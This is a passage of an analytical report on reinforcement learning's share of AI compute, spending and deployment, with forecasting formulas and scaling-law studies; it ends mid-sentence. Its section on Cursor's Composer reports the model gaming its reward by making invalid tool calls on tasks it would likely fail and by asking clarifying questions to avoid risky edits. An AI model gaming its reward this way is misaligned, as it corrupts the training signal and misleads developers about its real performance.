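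Estimates of total spending on environments are even rougher. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report on a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded in July 2026, puts the leading labs' combined 2026 budgets for RL environment data at well above $10 billion. The article's summary calls this their "data" budget, which could include examples for supervised fine-tuning. At $10 billion, the labs would be spending far less on environments than on compute, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

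Prices for individual items vary widely. Kourabi and Patel found that a copy of a website for training computer-using agents often cost about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds, so it probably spent between $4 million and $18 million on them. According to 许, a single top-quality coding task sold for more than $10,000 by mid-2026, partly because designing one could take an engineer a whole day.

Multiplying that price by the number of tasks in a training run would give an implausibly high total. To train V3.2, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At $10,000 each, they would have cost about $247 million, some forty times the estimated cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Software can produce many such tasks cheaply. The SWE-rebench project filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks, with a language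 model writing the installation instructions.

Counting purchases also leaves out much of what companies spend. OpenAI has been building its own team to produce human data, and xAI hires tutors directly, so some of the cost appears as wages. Google already owns the office and map software that other labs have to imitate. Labs also reuse the websites they buy for later models, so they may do a lot of RL in a year when they buy little. Spending on environments is therefore better evidence that a market for them exists than of how much of a company's compute or spending goes to RL.

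### What could resolve a forecast

Audited accounts would be a better basis for a forecast question, but companies are required to report little of what forecasters want to know. US accounts normally show the cost of revenue separately from R&D expenses, which helps to distinguish spending on serving customers from spending on research, but companies don't have to divide R&D by training stage.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, is the most promising recent source. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from it. One is that Anthropic has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but none covers how compute is split among pretraining, RL and serving customers. The commitments don't help much here, because Anthropic could use the capacity for any of the three. Forecasters should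 check later amendments to the filing but shouldn't write a question that depends on that split being disclosed.

| Indicator | What it could resolve | What it could not resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's final-run shares | Whether a company's released models take less than a stated share of R&D compute spending | How much of that spending goes to RL |
| SemiAnalysis's workload shares | Whether SemiAnalysis's estimate for post-training and RL passes a stated level | Whether RL itself has passed that level |
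| Scale AI's statement | Whether Scale reports a higher or lower share at a later date | RL's share of work inside the labs |
| Spending on environments | Whether a named analyst's estimate for one year exceeds a stated sum | RL compute, or the cost of environments built in-house |
| Price of a task | What buyers pay for a specified type of task in a given month | How much RL anyone does |
| Securities filings | Total R&D expenses, revenue and commitments | The split between pretraining and RL, unless the company chooses to report it |

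A forecasting question that uses SemiAnalysis's share figures needs to specify the edition of the model as well as the date. SemiAnalysis updates the model every quarter, so a later edition could revise the figures for an old quarter. It also sells the model separately from its newsletter, so the people resolving the question might have to pay to see it.

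## Measuring by deployment

Training budgets show how much developers invest in RL, but not how much people use the resulting systems. Forecasters can measure deployment by counting the released models that had any RL stage, adding up the use of models trained by RL to reason or act, or counting the systems that keep learning from rewards after release. Nearly all leading language models have had some RL, so the first count has almost no room to rise among them.

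### Released models with an RL stage

In 2024, when Meta could still release Llama 3 without online RL, it was uncertain what share of leading models would go on to have an RL stage. Judging by the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers surveyed, a forecast of that share made today would be close to 100%, whether RL went on to take 5% or 80% of training compute. The measure also counts Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning with a short RL stage, the same as Inkling 2 Small, although their RL ratios are below 0.0001 and about 4, respectively.

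Including less prominent models would lower the share, but someone would have to find out how developers trained each one. OpenRouter, a service that lets customers' programs send requests to many developers' models through one API, added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026, or about 600 by the end of November, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Many listings are also variants of the same model. For example, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* has separate entries for two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and for a batch-processing version of GPT-5 Mini.

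### The share of use

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, handled almost none of the tokens in early 2025 and more than half by November. RL's share of conference papers barely changed over the same period.

The count covers every token these models processed, including customers' input. By late 2025 the average request contained over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so input made up more than 90% of the total. Programming had grown from about 11% of tokens to more than half during the year, and programming requests often had over 20,000 tokens of input. Some of the rise in reasoning models' share therefore probably came from programmers sending them large amounts of code.

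Some reasoning models learned to reason through SFT on another model's answers, with little or no RL of their own. But many ordinary chat models went through RLHF, so the share of use going to models with *any* RL was probably well above half.

OpenRouter's 2026 report covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and focuses more on agents. OpenRouter scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's program, on seven signals, such as how often the program calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that score at least 0.5 out of 1 count as agentic, and those below 0.25 count as human.

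| Unit | Agentic keys' share, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 79% |
| Spending | 54% |
| Requests | 21% |

Agents thus account for a large majority of tokens, a small majority of spending and a minority of requests. The shares differ because an agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October the average agentic request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human one, and 99% of agentic tokens were input.

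Spending is the most useful of these units because it gives less weight to repeated reading. Customers pay nearly eight times as much for a newly processed input token as for one stored from an earlier request. But spending also depends on prices. In early January, tokens used through agentic keys cost $1.00 per million, compared with $0.82 for human keys. By the week of 9 November, those prices had fallen to $0.12 and $0.41. If agents keep moving to cheaper models, their share of spending could fall even as they do more work.

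These percentages are at best indirect evidence of RL's share, because they show demand for the kind of work that developers now use RL to train models to do. A customer could run a model trained without RL in an automated loop, and the key would still count as agentic.

### How well OpenRouter represents the market

When Aubakirova and colleagues studied OpenRouter, it handled less than 2% as many tokens as Alphabet. OpenRouter handled about 4.7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025. In its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Alphabet reported processing over 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products, or roughly 300 trillion a week.

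A year later OpenRouter was much larger, processing 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 320 trillion a week. OpenRouter therefore carried about three-quarters as much traffic as Google's API. This comparison overstates OpenRouter's relative size, because the API figure omits most of what Google's own products process.

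OpenRouter's customers are still atypical, despite the larger volume. They can change models from one request to the next, and many choose on price. By contrast, most of the billion people who use the Gemini app probably use Google's default model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

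Aubakirova and colleagues also warn that their data leave out enterprise use, models that customers run on their own machines, and closed internal systems. OpenRouter's usage shares are therefore decent evidence of what cost-conscious programmers choose, but weak evidence about AI use in general.

Long-term forecasts that depend on these figures also face the risk that OpenRouter's new owner could change what the service publishes. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

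### Models that learned from an RL-trained teacher

Suppose a company trains one large model by RL, distils it into a dozen small ones and releases only the small ones. If every company did this, counting only models with their own RL stage would put RL's share of use at zero, even though every released model depends on RL.

Something close to this may already affect OpenRouter's figures, because *DeepSeek-V4* describes a final model distilled from RL-trained experts. A successor to that model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, was the most used on OpenRouter in early December 2026, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. That was 28% less than the week before, which implies about 108 trillion in late November. Adding the other V4.1 Flash listing brings that earlier week's total to about 121 trillion, nearly half of the tokens OpenRouter processed.

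If DeepSeek built V4.1 the same way as V4, classifying this one model family differently would change RL's share of tokens by almost 50 percentage points. RL's share of spending would change much less, because V4.1 Flash is open-weight, and open-weight models together account for only about a quarter of spending.

Counting every model that RL has influenced, even indirectly, would cause the opposite problem, because text written by RL-trained models is now all over the web and almost any new model learns from some of it during pretraining. A workable compromise is to count a model if its developer used RL on the model itself or on a teacher whose outputs or probabilities the model learned from directly. Forecasters should report these two groups separately, since the first can shrink while the second grows.

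### Systems that keep learning after release

Most RL ends before customers see the model. Even Cursor, which sells a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model by RL in a simulated copy of that tool, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. But Cursor has also used its customers' reactions as rewards, first for a feature called Tab and then for Composer.

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

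0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It learns when to show nothing, so nobody has to build a separate filter for bad suggestions.

Because the method needs data from the current version of the model, Cursor has to release each update and see how programmers respond before it can calculate the next one, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

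Composer is a full coding agent, and its cycle takes about five hours. As described by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests to catch anything that has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, this training had the following effects:

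| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor does not report the underlying rates or the margins of error. But they come from real work, which is harder to game than a benchmark.

Composer still found ways to game the reward. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and its editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor fixed the first problem by scoring invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

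It is unclear how many other companies do this. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual and write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelers' work, with new releases every few months. This is one company's description of its competitors, some of which may have changed their methods since. The clearest documented cases are two products from a single firm, so the share of live language-model systems that learn this way is probably small.

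It may not grow quickly. Cursor gets a reaction to most edits within an hour, and its five-hour cycle depends on that. As agents take on longer tasks, people will check the agents' work less often, although each judgement will cover a complete result. Other products may also lack a signal as clear as whether someone kept the code.

### Robots, cars and recommendations

In Brodsky's interview *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award for developing RL, says people already use it "a lot in robotics". He doesn't say what share of robotics uses it, and RL's role varies by task. A physical robot learns slowly by trial and error and can damage itself when it falls, so most of the practice has to take place in simulation. Simulation works well for walking, where RL is a standard method. Handling varied objects is harder to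 simulate, and developers often start by training the robot to imitate human demonstrations.

Matt Riemer, an IBM researcher whom Brodsky also interviewed, considers exploration both RL's biggest selling point and the biggest limit on its use in the real world. He mentions early successes in drug discovery and water treatment, but these don't show that RL is the main method in either field. Cursor's researchers make the related point that RL works so well for coding because a computer is much easier to simulate faithfully than a robot's surroundings.

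Driverless cars face the same limit, since no company can let a car learn by crashing on public roads. But developers have large stores of recorded human driving, so imitation is a natural starting point. RL can then improve the driving in simulation, with rewards for making progress and penalties for crashes. If a car is trained with both methods, it would be misleading to credit RL with most of its driving ability without knowing how much each stage added.

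Recommendation systems are the easiest to misclassify. A typical system learns from past behaviour to predict what someone will click or watch, then ranks items by those predictions. This is supervised learning, even if the company retrains the system every day on new clicks. A system uses RL if it learns which recommendations to make from the rewards they bring, such as whether a person returns the next week. Without this distinction, a count of systems that "keep learning after release" would include many recommenders that use no RL.

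### Which measure to forecast

Learning from live rewards is the best of the deployment measures for a new forecast. It seems to be rare among language models and could plausibly stay rare or become routine. A large rise would mean developers had changed how they make and maintain their systems. The main difficulty is that companies don't have to disclose it. A forecaster could fix a list in advance, such as the ten most-used coding agents, and count the developers that publicly report updating a released model's weights at least once a month using rewards from live use. This would miss companies that don't report the practice, so the count would be a lower limit.

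The share of use going to reasoning models is now a less informative measure, because it had already passed half in 2025 and developers have since made reasoning a normal feature of their main models. The agentic share of spending, at 54%, could still rise or fall substantially. But it measures how customers use models, so it could stay high even if developers found a way to train agents without RL.

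## Forecasting the crossover from growth rates

A forecaster can estimate roughly when RL compute will pass pretraining compute using only the current RL ratio and the yearly growth of each kind of compute. Counts of papers or tokens can't be used to predict this date. Epoch AI published such a forecast in May 2025, and enough has happened since to compare it with real models.

### The crossover formula

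Let r₀ be the RL ratio at the start. Suppose RL compute grows by a factor of g each year and pretraining compute by a factor of h. After t years the ratio is

r₀ × (g/h)ᵗ

The crossover comes when this equals 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t = ln(1/r₀) / ln(g/h)

For example, if the ratio is 0.05, RL compute grows tenfold a year and pretraining compute doubles each year, then g/h is 5 and the crossover is about 1.9 years away (3.00/1.61). If pretraining compute grows as fast as RL compute, the ratio stays at 0.05 and there is no crossover.

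An error in r₀ matters less when g/h is larger. If the true r₀ is twice the assumed value, the crossover comes earlier by ln 2 / ln(g/h) years, which is about five months when g/h is 5 and six or seven weeks when g/h is 250.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it would grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

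The tenfold figure came from a single pair of models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were released four months apart. When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics test against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute from the low end of the curve, where a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25%. If the chart had measured total training compute, that version could hardly have done competition mathematics, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with their pretraining mostly unfinished. The inference is convincing, but it is much less clear that one jump between two models gives a rate that will continue.

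The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that known RL stages used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs, such as xAI's for Grok 3, used more than 10²⁶. RL was therefore behind by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, g is 1,000. With h at 4, the formula gives 10 to 15 months. Counting from May 2025, RL would have caught up between March and August 2026.

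Epoch AI also used a remark from Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he wrote that AI companies were at a "crossover point". He meant a period when a new method is early on its scaling curve, so a little money buys large gains and several companies can produce good reasoning models at once. He didn't mean that RL was overtaking pretraining.

The dollar amounts in Amodei's essay are more useful. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and then billions. At Epoch AI's pace of a tenfold increase every three to five months, going from $1 million to $100 million would take six to ten months. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures described real models, but they are at least plausible. Amodei put the cost of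 training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so a $1 million RL stage on a model of that size would give a ratio of a few percent, close to DeepSeek-R1's.

### The same rates applied to a single model

Epoch AI compared RL with the largest training runs anywhere. A single model's own pretraining is usually much smaller, so the same growth rates give an earlier date. Starting from R1's ratio of about 0.05 in January 2025, tenfold growth every four months gives

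t = ln(20) / ln(1,000/4) = 3.00 / 5.52 ≈ 0.54 years

which is August 2025. The next table repeats the calculation for the rest of Epoch AI's range, and for the older estimate that R1's ratio was 0.2.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | g (per year) | Crossover if r₀ = 0.05 | Crossover if r₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 | June 2025 | April 2025 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | August 2025 | May 2025 |
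| 5 months | 250 | October 2025 | June 2025 |

There is little sign that the crossover came that early. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis thought RL spending was still small, which counts against such an early crossover.

OpenAI may have been closer to the crossover than most labs. If its models shared a base, as Kourabi and Patel report, o3's ratio was ten times o1's, however much compute the base model took. If o1's ratio was 0.05, o3's was 0.5, and a GPT-5 model needed only twice as much RL as o3 to reach the crossover. But if o1's ratio was 0.005, o3's was only 0.05, about the same as R1's.

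### A line from DeepSeek-R1 to Beam

With a later model as a second point, a forecaster can estimate g/h from the ratios themselves. Marshall dates Reflection AI's preview of Beam to 5 October 2026, 21 months after R1. Lambert's lower bound for Beam's ratio is 1.7, or 34 times R1's. Spread over 1.75 years, that is growth of about 7.5 times a year, and

t = ln(20) / ln(7.5) = 3.00 / 2.01 ≈ 1.49 years

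which puts the crossover in July 2026. If R1's ratio was 0.2, the growth falls to 3.4 times a year, but the crossover moves only to May 2026, because the line still has to end at Beam.

These are different companies using different chips, and two points can't establish a trend. The choice of the second model also matters far more than the value of r₀. Two models that the earlier comparisons left out have low ratios. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pretraining took 1.28 million of the 1.49 million GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final training runs, so the RL ratio was at most 0.16 even if all the rest was RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for RL and about 35,000 for continued pretraining, which is more next-token training of an existing model. Counting that model's original pretraining would lower the ratio further.

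| Second model | RL ratio | Growth in the ratio, per year | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 4 | 10.9 times | April 2026 |
| Beam, from the technical report's pretraining time | 2.2 | 8.7 times | June 2026 |
| Beam, Lambert's lower bound | 1.7 | 7.5 times | July 2026 |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | at most 0.16 | at most 3.9 times | March 2027 or later |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, October 2026 | about 0.17 (dollars) | 2.0 times | Spring 2029 |
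| Indic-first model, October 2026 | at most 0.02 | falling | Never |

All six lines start from R1 at 0.05. A forecaster who chose Beam because it was in the news would have picked one of the highest ratios any developer has disclosed.

Even for R1 and Beam, the ratio grew almost entirely because of RL. Beam's pretraining took only about a tenth more FLOP than that of R1's base model, so h was close to 1. If a developer had expanded RL just as quickly but also quadrupled its pretraining compute every year, its ratio would only have doubled each year, and it would reach the crossover in 2029. This is a reason not to apply the 7.5 to a company that is training much larger base models.

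Cursor's Composer models offer a cleaner comparison, because the company and the base model stayed the same. Cursor announced its 20-fold increase in RL "a few months" after releasing Composer 1. If that means four to six months, and if the 20-fold figure refers to compute, RL grew tenfold every three to five months, the same range as Epoch AI's. The rate was therefore realistic, for at least one more increase, for a company that started with little RL and kept its base model.

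The SemiAnalysis chart in Lambert's lecture also follows the same companies throughout, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Their ratio of post-training to pretraining compute rises from 0.07 in early 2024 to 7.9 in late 2026, or about 5.4-fold a year. At that constant rate, it would pass 1 around August 2025. But if RL spending was still small in June 2025, the ratio probably stayed low for longer and then rose faster, putting the real crossover later.

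All of these dates are based on chip time or money. Measured in FLOP, the crossover may still be ahead. Beam's ratio in FLOP was probably between 0.3 and 0.8, and R1's was below 0.05. If R1's was between 0.02 and 0.05, lines through the two models' ratios reach 1 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. This forecast has all the weaknesses of the others, but it is still useful because nobody yet knows the date of the crossover in FLOP.

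### Why the growth has to slow

Epoch AI's middle rate implies that the ratio grows by a factor of 250 a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 0.05 to almost 800 by October 2026, but the highest known ratio is about 4. Epoch AI had expected RL's growth to slow.

RL's share of the compute for the two stages is

s = r / (1 + r)

While RL has 5% of training compute, a developer can expand it about twentyfold by moving compute from pretraining. Once RL has half, moving the rest would only double it. If total training compute grows fourfold in a year, it grows about 1.6-fold in four months, so a developer at the crossover could raise RL compute at most 3.2-fold in the next four months, even if it stopped pretraining entirely. Another tenfold step would need compute from elsewhere, such as what is used to run experiments or serve customers. Once RL's share stops rising, RL compute can grow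 only as fast as the total.

For this reason, forecasters shouldn't extend a share exponentially. A ratio can grow exponentially without contradiction, and when it does, the share follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, the fastest growth at 50% and then a gradual approach to 100%:

s = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀) × (g/h)⁻ᵗ)

The curve's approach to 100% is also an assumption. Developers may always want a substantial amount of pretraining, and the curve would then level off below 100%. The table shows three curves fitted to the same two points, R1's share of 5% and Beam's share of 63%, using the ratio of 1.7.

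| | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 100% | S-curve, ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (R1) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| January 2026 | 21% | 27% | 37% |
| October 2026 (Beam) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| January 2027 | 91% | 74% | 66% |
| January 2028 | 398% | 95% | 70% |
| Passes 50% | August 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |

The exponential curve looks reasonable at first but reaches impossible values within 15 months of the last data point. All three curves pass 50% within about four months of one another, so the choice between them hardly affects a forecast of the crossover, though it matters a great deal when forecasting whether RL will reach 80%. The two S-curves match exactly at the known points but differ by 25 percentage points in January 2028, and more data from before the crossover would do little to show which is right. Where RL's share levels off depends on whether extra RL keeps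 improving models enough to justify its cost.

RL's maximum share is lower when the total includes all of a company's compute. If customers use 40% of a lab's compute, as Patel estimated, RL can't exceed 60% until the customers' share falls. Counting experiments can also change the starting ratio of RL to pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* finds that development, meaning everything outside the final runs, took 82% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3. With development included, pretraining took 4.07 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, which raises the upper limit on the ratio from 0.16 to 1.05. A forecaster who mixed the two ways of counting could therefore find a crossover where none had happened.

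### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI was right that RL would soon stop being a minor use of compute. Within 18 months of the forecast, Beam had passed the crossover in GPU-hours, and Composer 1.5 had at least come close. Epoch AI was also right to treat tenfold growth every few months as temporary.

Neither model confirms the forecast itself, though. Epoch AI predicted that RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs, which already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Beam's RL probably used about 40 to 100 times less compute than that.

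Only the leading companies could have met Epoch AI's condition, and they don't publish the figures needed to check it. SemiAnalysis's chart suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have gone well beyond it, but its estimates are too rough to confirm this. It is more likely than not that at least one of them ran RL on the scale of its largest pretraining run by the end of 2026. The first such run could fall anywhere from the second half of 2025 onwards.

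The wording would also have made the forecast hard to score. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or at some point during it. The Decoder took it to mean as early as the following year, while Epoch AI wrote "perhaps within a year" in its main text, which would be May 2026. At the growth rates Epoch AI assumed, RL compute could have increased more than a hundredfold between the earliest and latest of those dates.

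## Whether returns justify a larger share for reinforcement learning

A developer should move compute from pretraining to RL as long as the last GPU-hour of RL improves the model more than the last GPU-hour of pretraining. To find the point where the two are equal, the developer needs a curve for each stage that shows how much the model improves as compute increases. Researchers have been fitting such curves to pretraining since 2020, but the first large study of RL curves for language models appeared in October 2025.

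### The S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Its pass rate, the average share of attempts that were right, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the *ceiling*, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the *midpoint*, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The *exponent* B sets the steepness, and a larger B concentrates more of the gain near the midpoint. Each set of values applies to one base model and one set of training problems.

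The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs tested one design choice each and took up to 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest run took 100,000, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted the second half much less accurately. Fitted to the same first half, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the real curve flattened near 0.65.

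For the longest run, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. Calculating pass rates also requires R₀, which we assume is 0.30 in the table below. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. Its pass rate is then 0.30 + 0.93 × (0.645 − 0.30), or about 0.62.

| GPU-hours of RL | Share of total gain | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
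|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | 0.396 | |
| 12,500 | 56% | 0.492 | 9.6 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 0.577 | 8.5 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.621 | 4.4 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.637 | 1.6 points |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% | 0.643 | 0.5 points |

The second half of the run used 50,000 GPU-hours and added 1.6 points, which is less than the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling.

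Several changes raised the ceiling; if it were fixed, a developer in this position should stop. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer answers raised that of the final recipe from 0.610 to 0.645. A larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, reached a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. The last result matters most for the split between pretraining and RL, because a better base model made each hour of RL more effective.

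Short runs can also make the wrong recipe look better. A run with a smaller batch reached its midpoint at only 2,542 GPU-hours, but its ceiling was 0.610. Assuming the same starting pass rate, the small-batch recipe would lead by about 13 points at 10,000 GPU-hours and fall behind at roughly 40,000.

Later work supports the shape of the curve more than its use for long-range prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that extrapolation is reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute most researchers can afford. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to a system that generates its own training problems. Removing some of the data changed the fitted ceiling by only about 1%, but nobody can observe the true ceiling, so a stable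 estimate could still be wrong.

Beam's RL took about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study, and much of it was on agent tasks. The S-shaped law is therefore good evidence that returns diminish for a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, but poor evidence of where returns run out for a developer that keeps changing both.

### From slopes to shares

Around the middle of an S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. Suppose RL adds b_RL points per tenfold increase and pretraining adds b_pre, and that the two effects simply add up. The value of one more GPU-hour is then proportional to b_RL / C_RL for RL and b_pre / C_pre for pretraining. Setting these equal gives the best split:

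RL share = b_RL / (b_RL + b_pre)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points in RL and 14 in pretraining, RL should get 30% of the two stages' combined compute, whatever the budget. This is the author's simplified model, which ignores interactions between the stages. In this model, the best share for RL grows with the budget only if RL's gain per tenfold increase rises relative to pretraining's.

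Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that pattern in chess. They pretrained small language models on human games written as sequences of moves, fine-tuned them on traces of possible continuations, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct. Chess requires little enough compute that they could try 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, which would take far too much compute with large language models.

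Models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to all the runs and used it to estimate the best split at other model sizes and budgets. The estimated best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did.

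The best RL share rose by 8 percentage points while the number of parameters rose 13.6-fold, or about 7 points per tenfold increase. If that trend continued at larger sizes, the best share would be 39% for a model with Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and would reach 50% at around 900 billion.

There are reasons not to trust these numbers. The search covered total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, and Beam's pretraining alone used more than 3,000 times the upper limit. The formula also models RL's returns as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which works only before the plateau. Measured slopes shrank when stronger models neared the top score on easy puzzles. Because the formula has no ceiling, it will tend to overestimate the optimal amount of RL at large budgets.

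The result also depends on the scoring method. The shares above maximise accuracy on the first attempt. When Shen and colleagues instead counted a puzzle as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same compute. On hard puzzles, RL made some correct moves more likely that the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen, but it also made wrong ones more likely.

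Finally, the puzzles used in RL tested the same skill as the benchmark. A general-purpose model is also judged on thousands of subjects that its RL didn't cover, which should raise the value of pretraining. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Longer pretraining again made RL more productive, but they didn't estimate the best split between the two.

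### A model in which the best RL share falls again

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux et al., 2026) addresses the question mathematically. (The lead author is Nishil Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) In the model, pretraining finds the useful features in the data. SFT then corrects individual decisions using labels that are sometimes wrong, while RL gives a reward only if all six decisions in an episode are right.

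If each of six decisions is right with probability P, the reward arrives with probability P⁶. That is 1.6% when P is 0.5 and 53% when P is 0.9. RL on its own therefore starts with a long period of almost no learning, and some SFT beforehand shortens that period. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a real 1-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics.

The best split found among pretraining, SFT and RL gave pretraining the largest share. As the budget grew, RL's share rose at first and then fell. It probably fell because a longer SFT stage also improves the accuracy that RL eventually reaches, so a developer with a larger budget does better to lengthen SFT. Noisier SFT labels shifted the best split towards RL.

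The size of the pretraining share shouldn't be taken literally. The calculation assumes 1,000 passes over the pretraining data, and its equations make pretraining compute proportional to the number of passes, but language models usually see most of their text once or a few times. The calculation also uses single-layer networks, freezes their features after pretraining, and treats labels as free. It is still useful for showing that the best RL share can fall as budgets grow, even though RL still works.

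This is consistent with the chess study, which kept its SFT recipe fixed and stayed mostly below the plateau, so it was unlikely to find such a fall. Both studies also assume that the developer trains a new base model each time. A company that reuses a base model, as OpenAI reportedly did, may put nearly all its new training compute into RL for a year or two and still split its compute much more evenly for its next base model.

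### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford makes the best-known case against scaling RL in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compares RL with inference compute, which developers can increase by letting a finished model reason for longer.

In two charts that OpenAI published with o1, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

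That figure is rounded up. At 33 points per 100-fold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's o3 chart, described earlier, goes from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times for the same gain. Ord also points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same results, as one would expect if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this isn't an independent check.

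The argument about cost is stronger. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by

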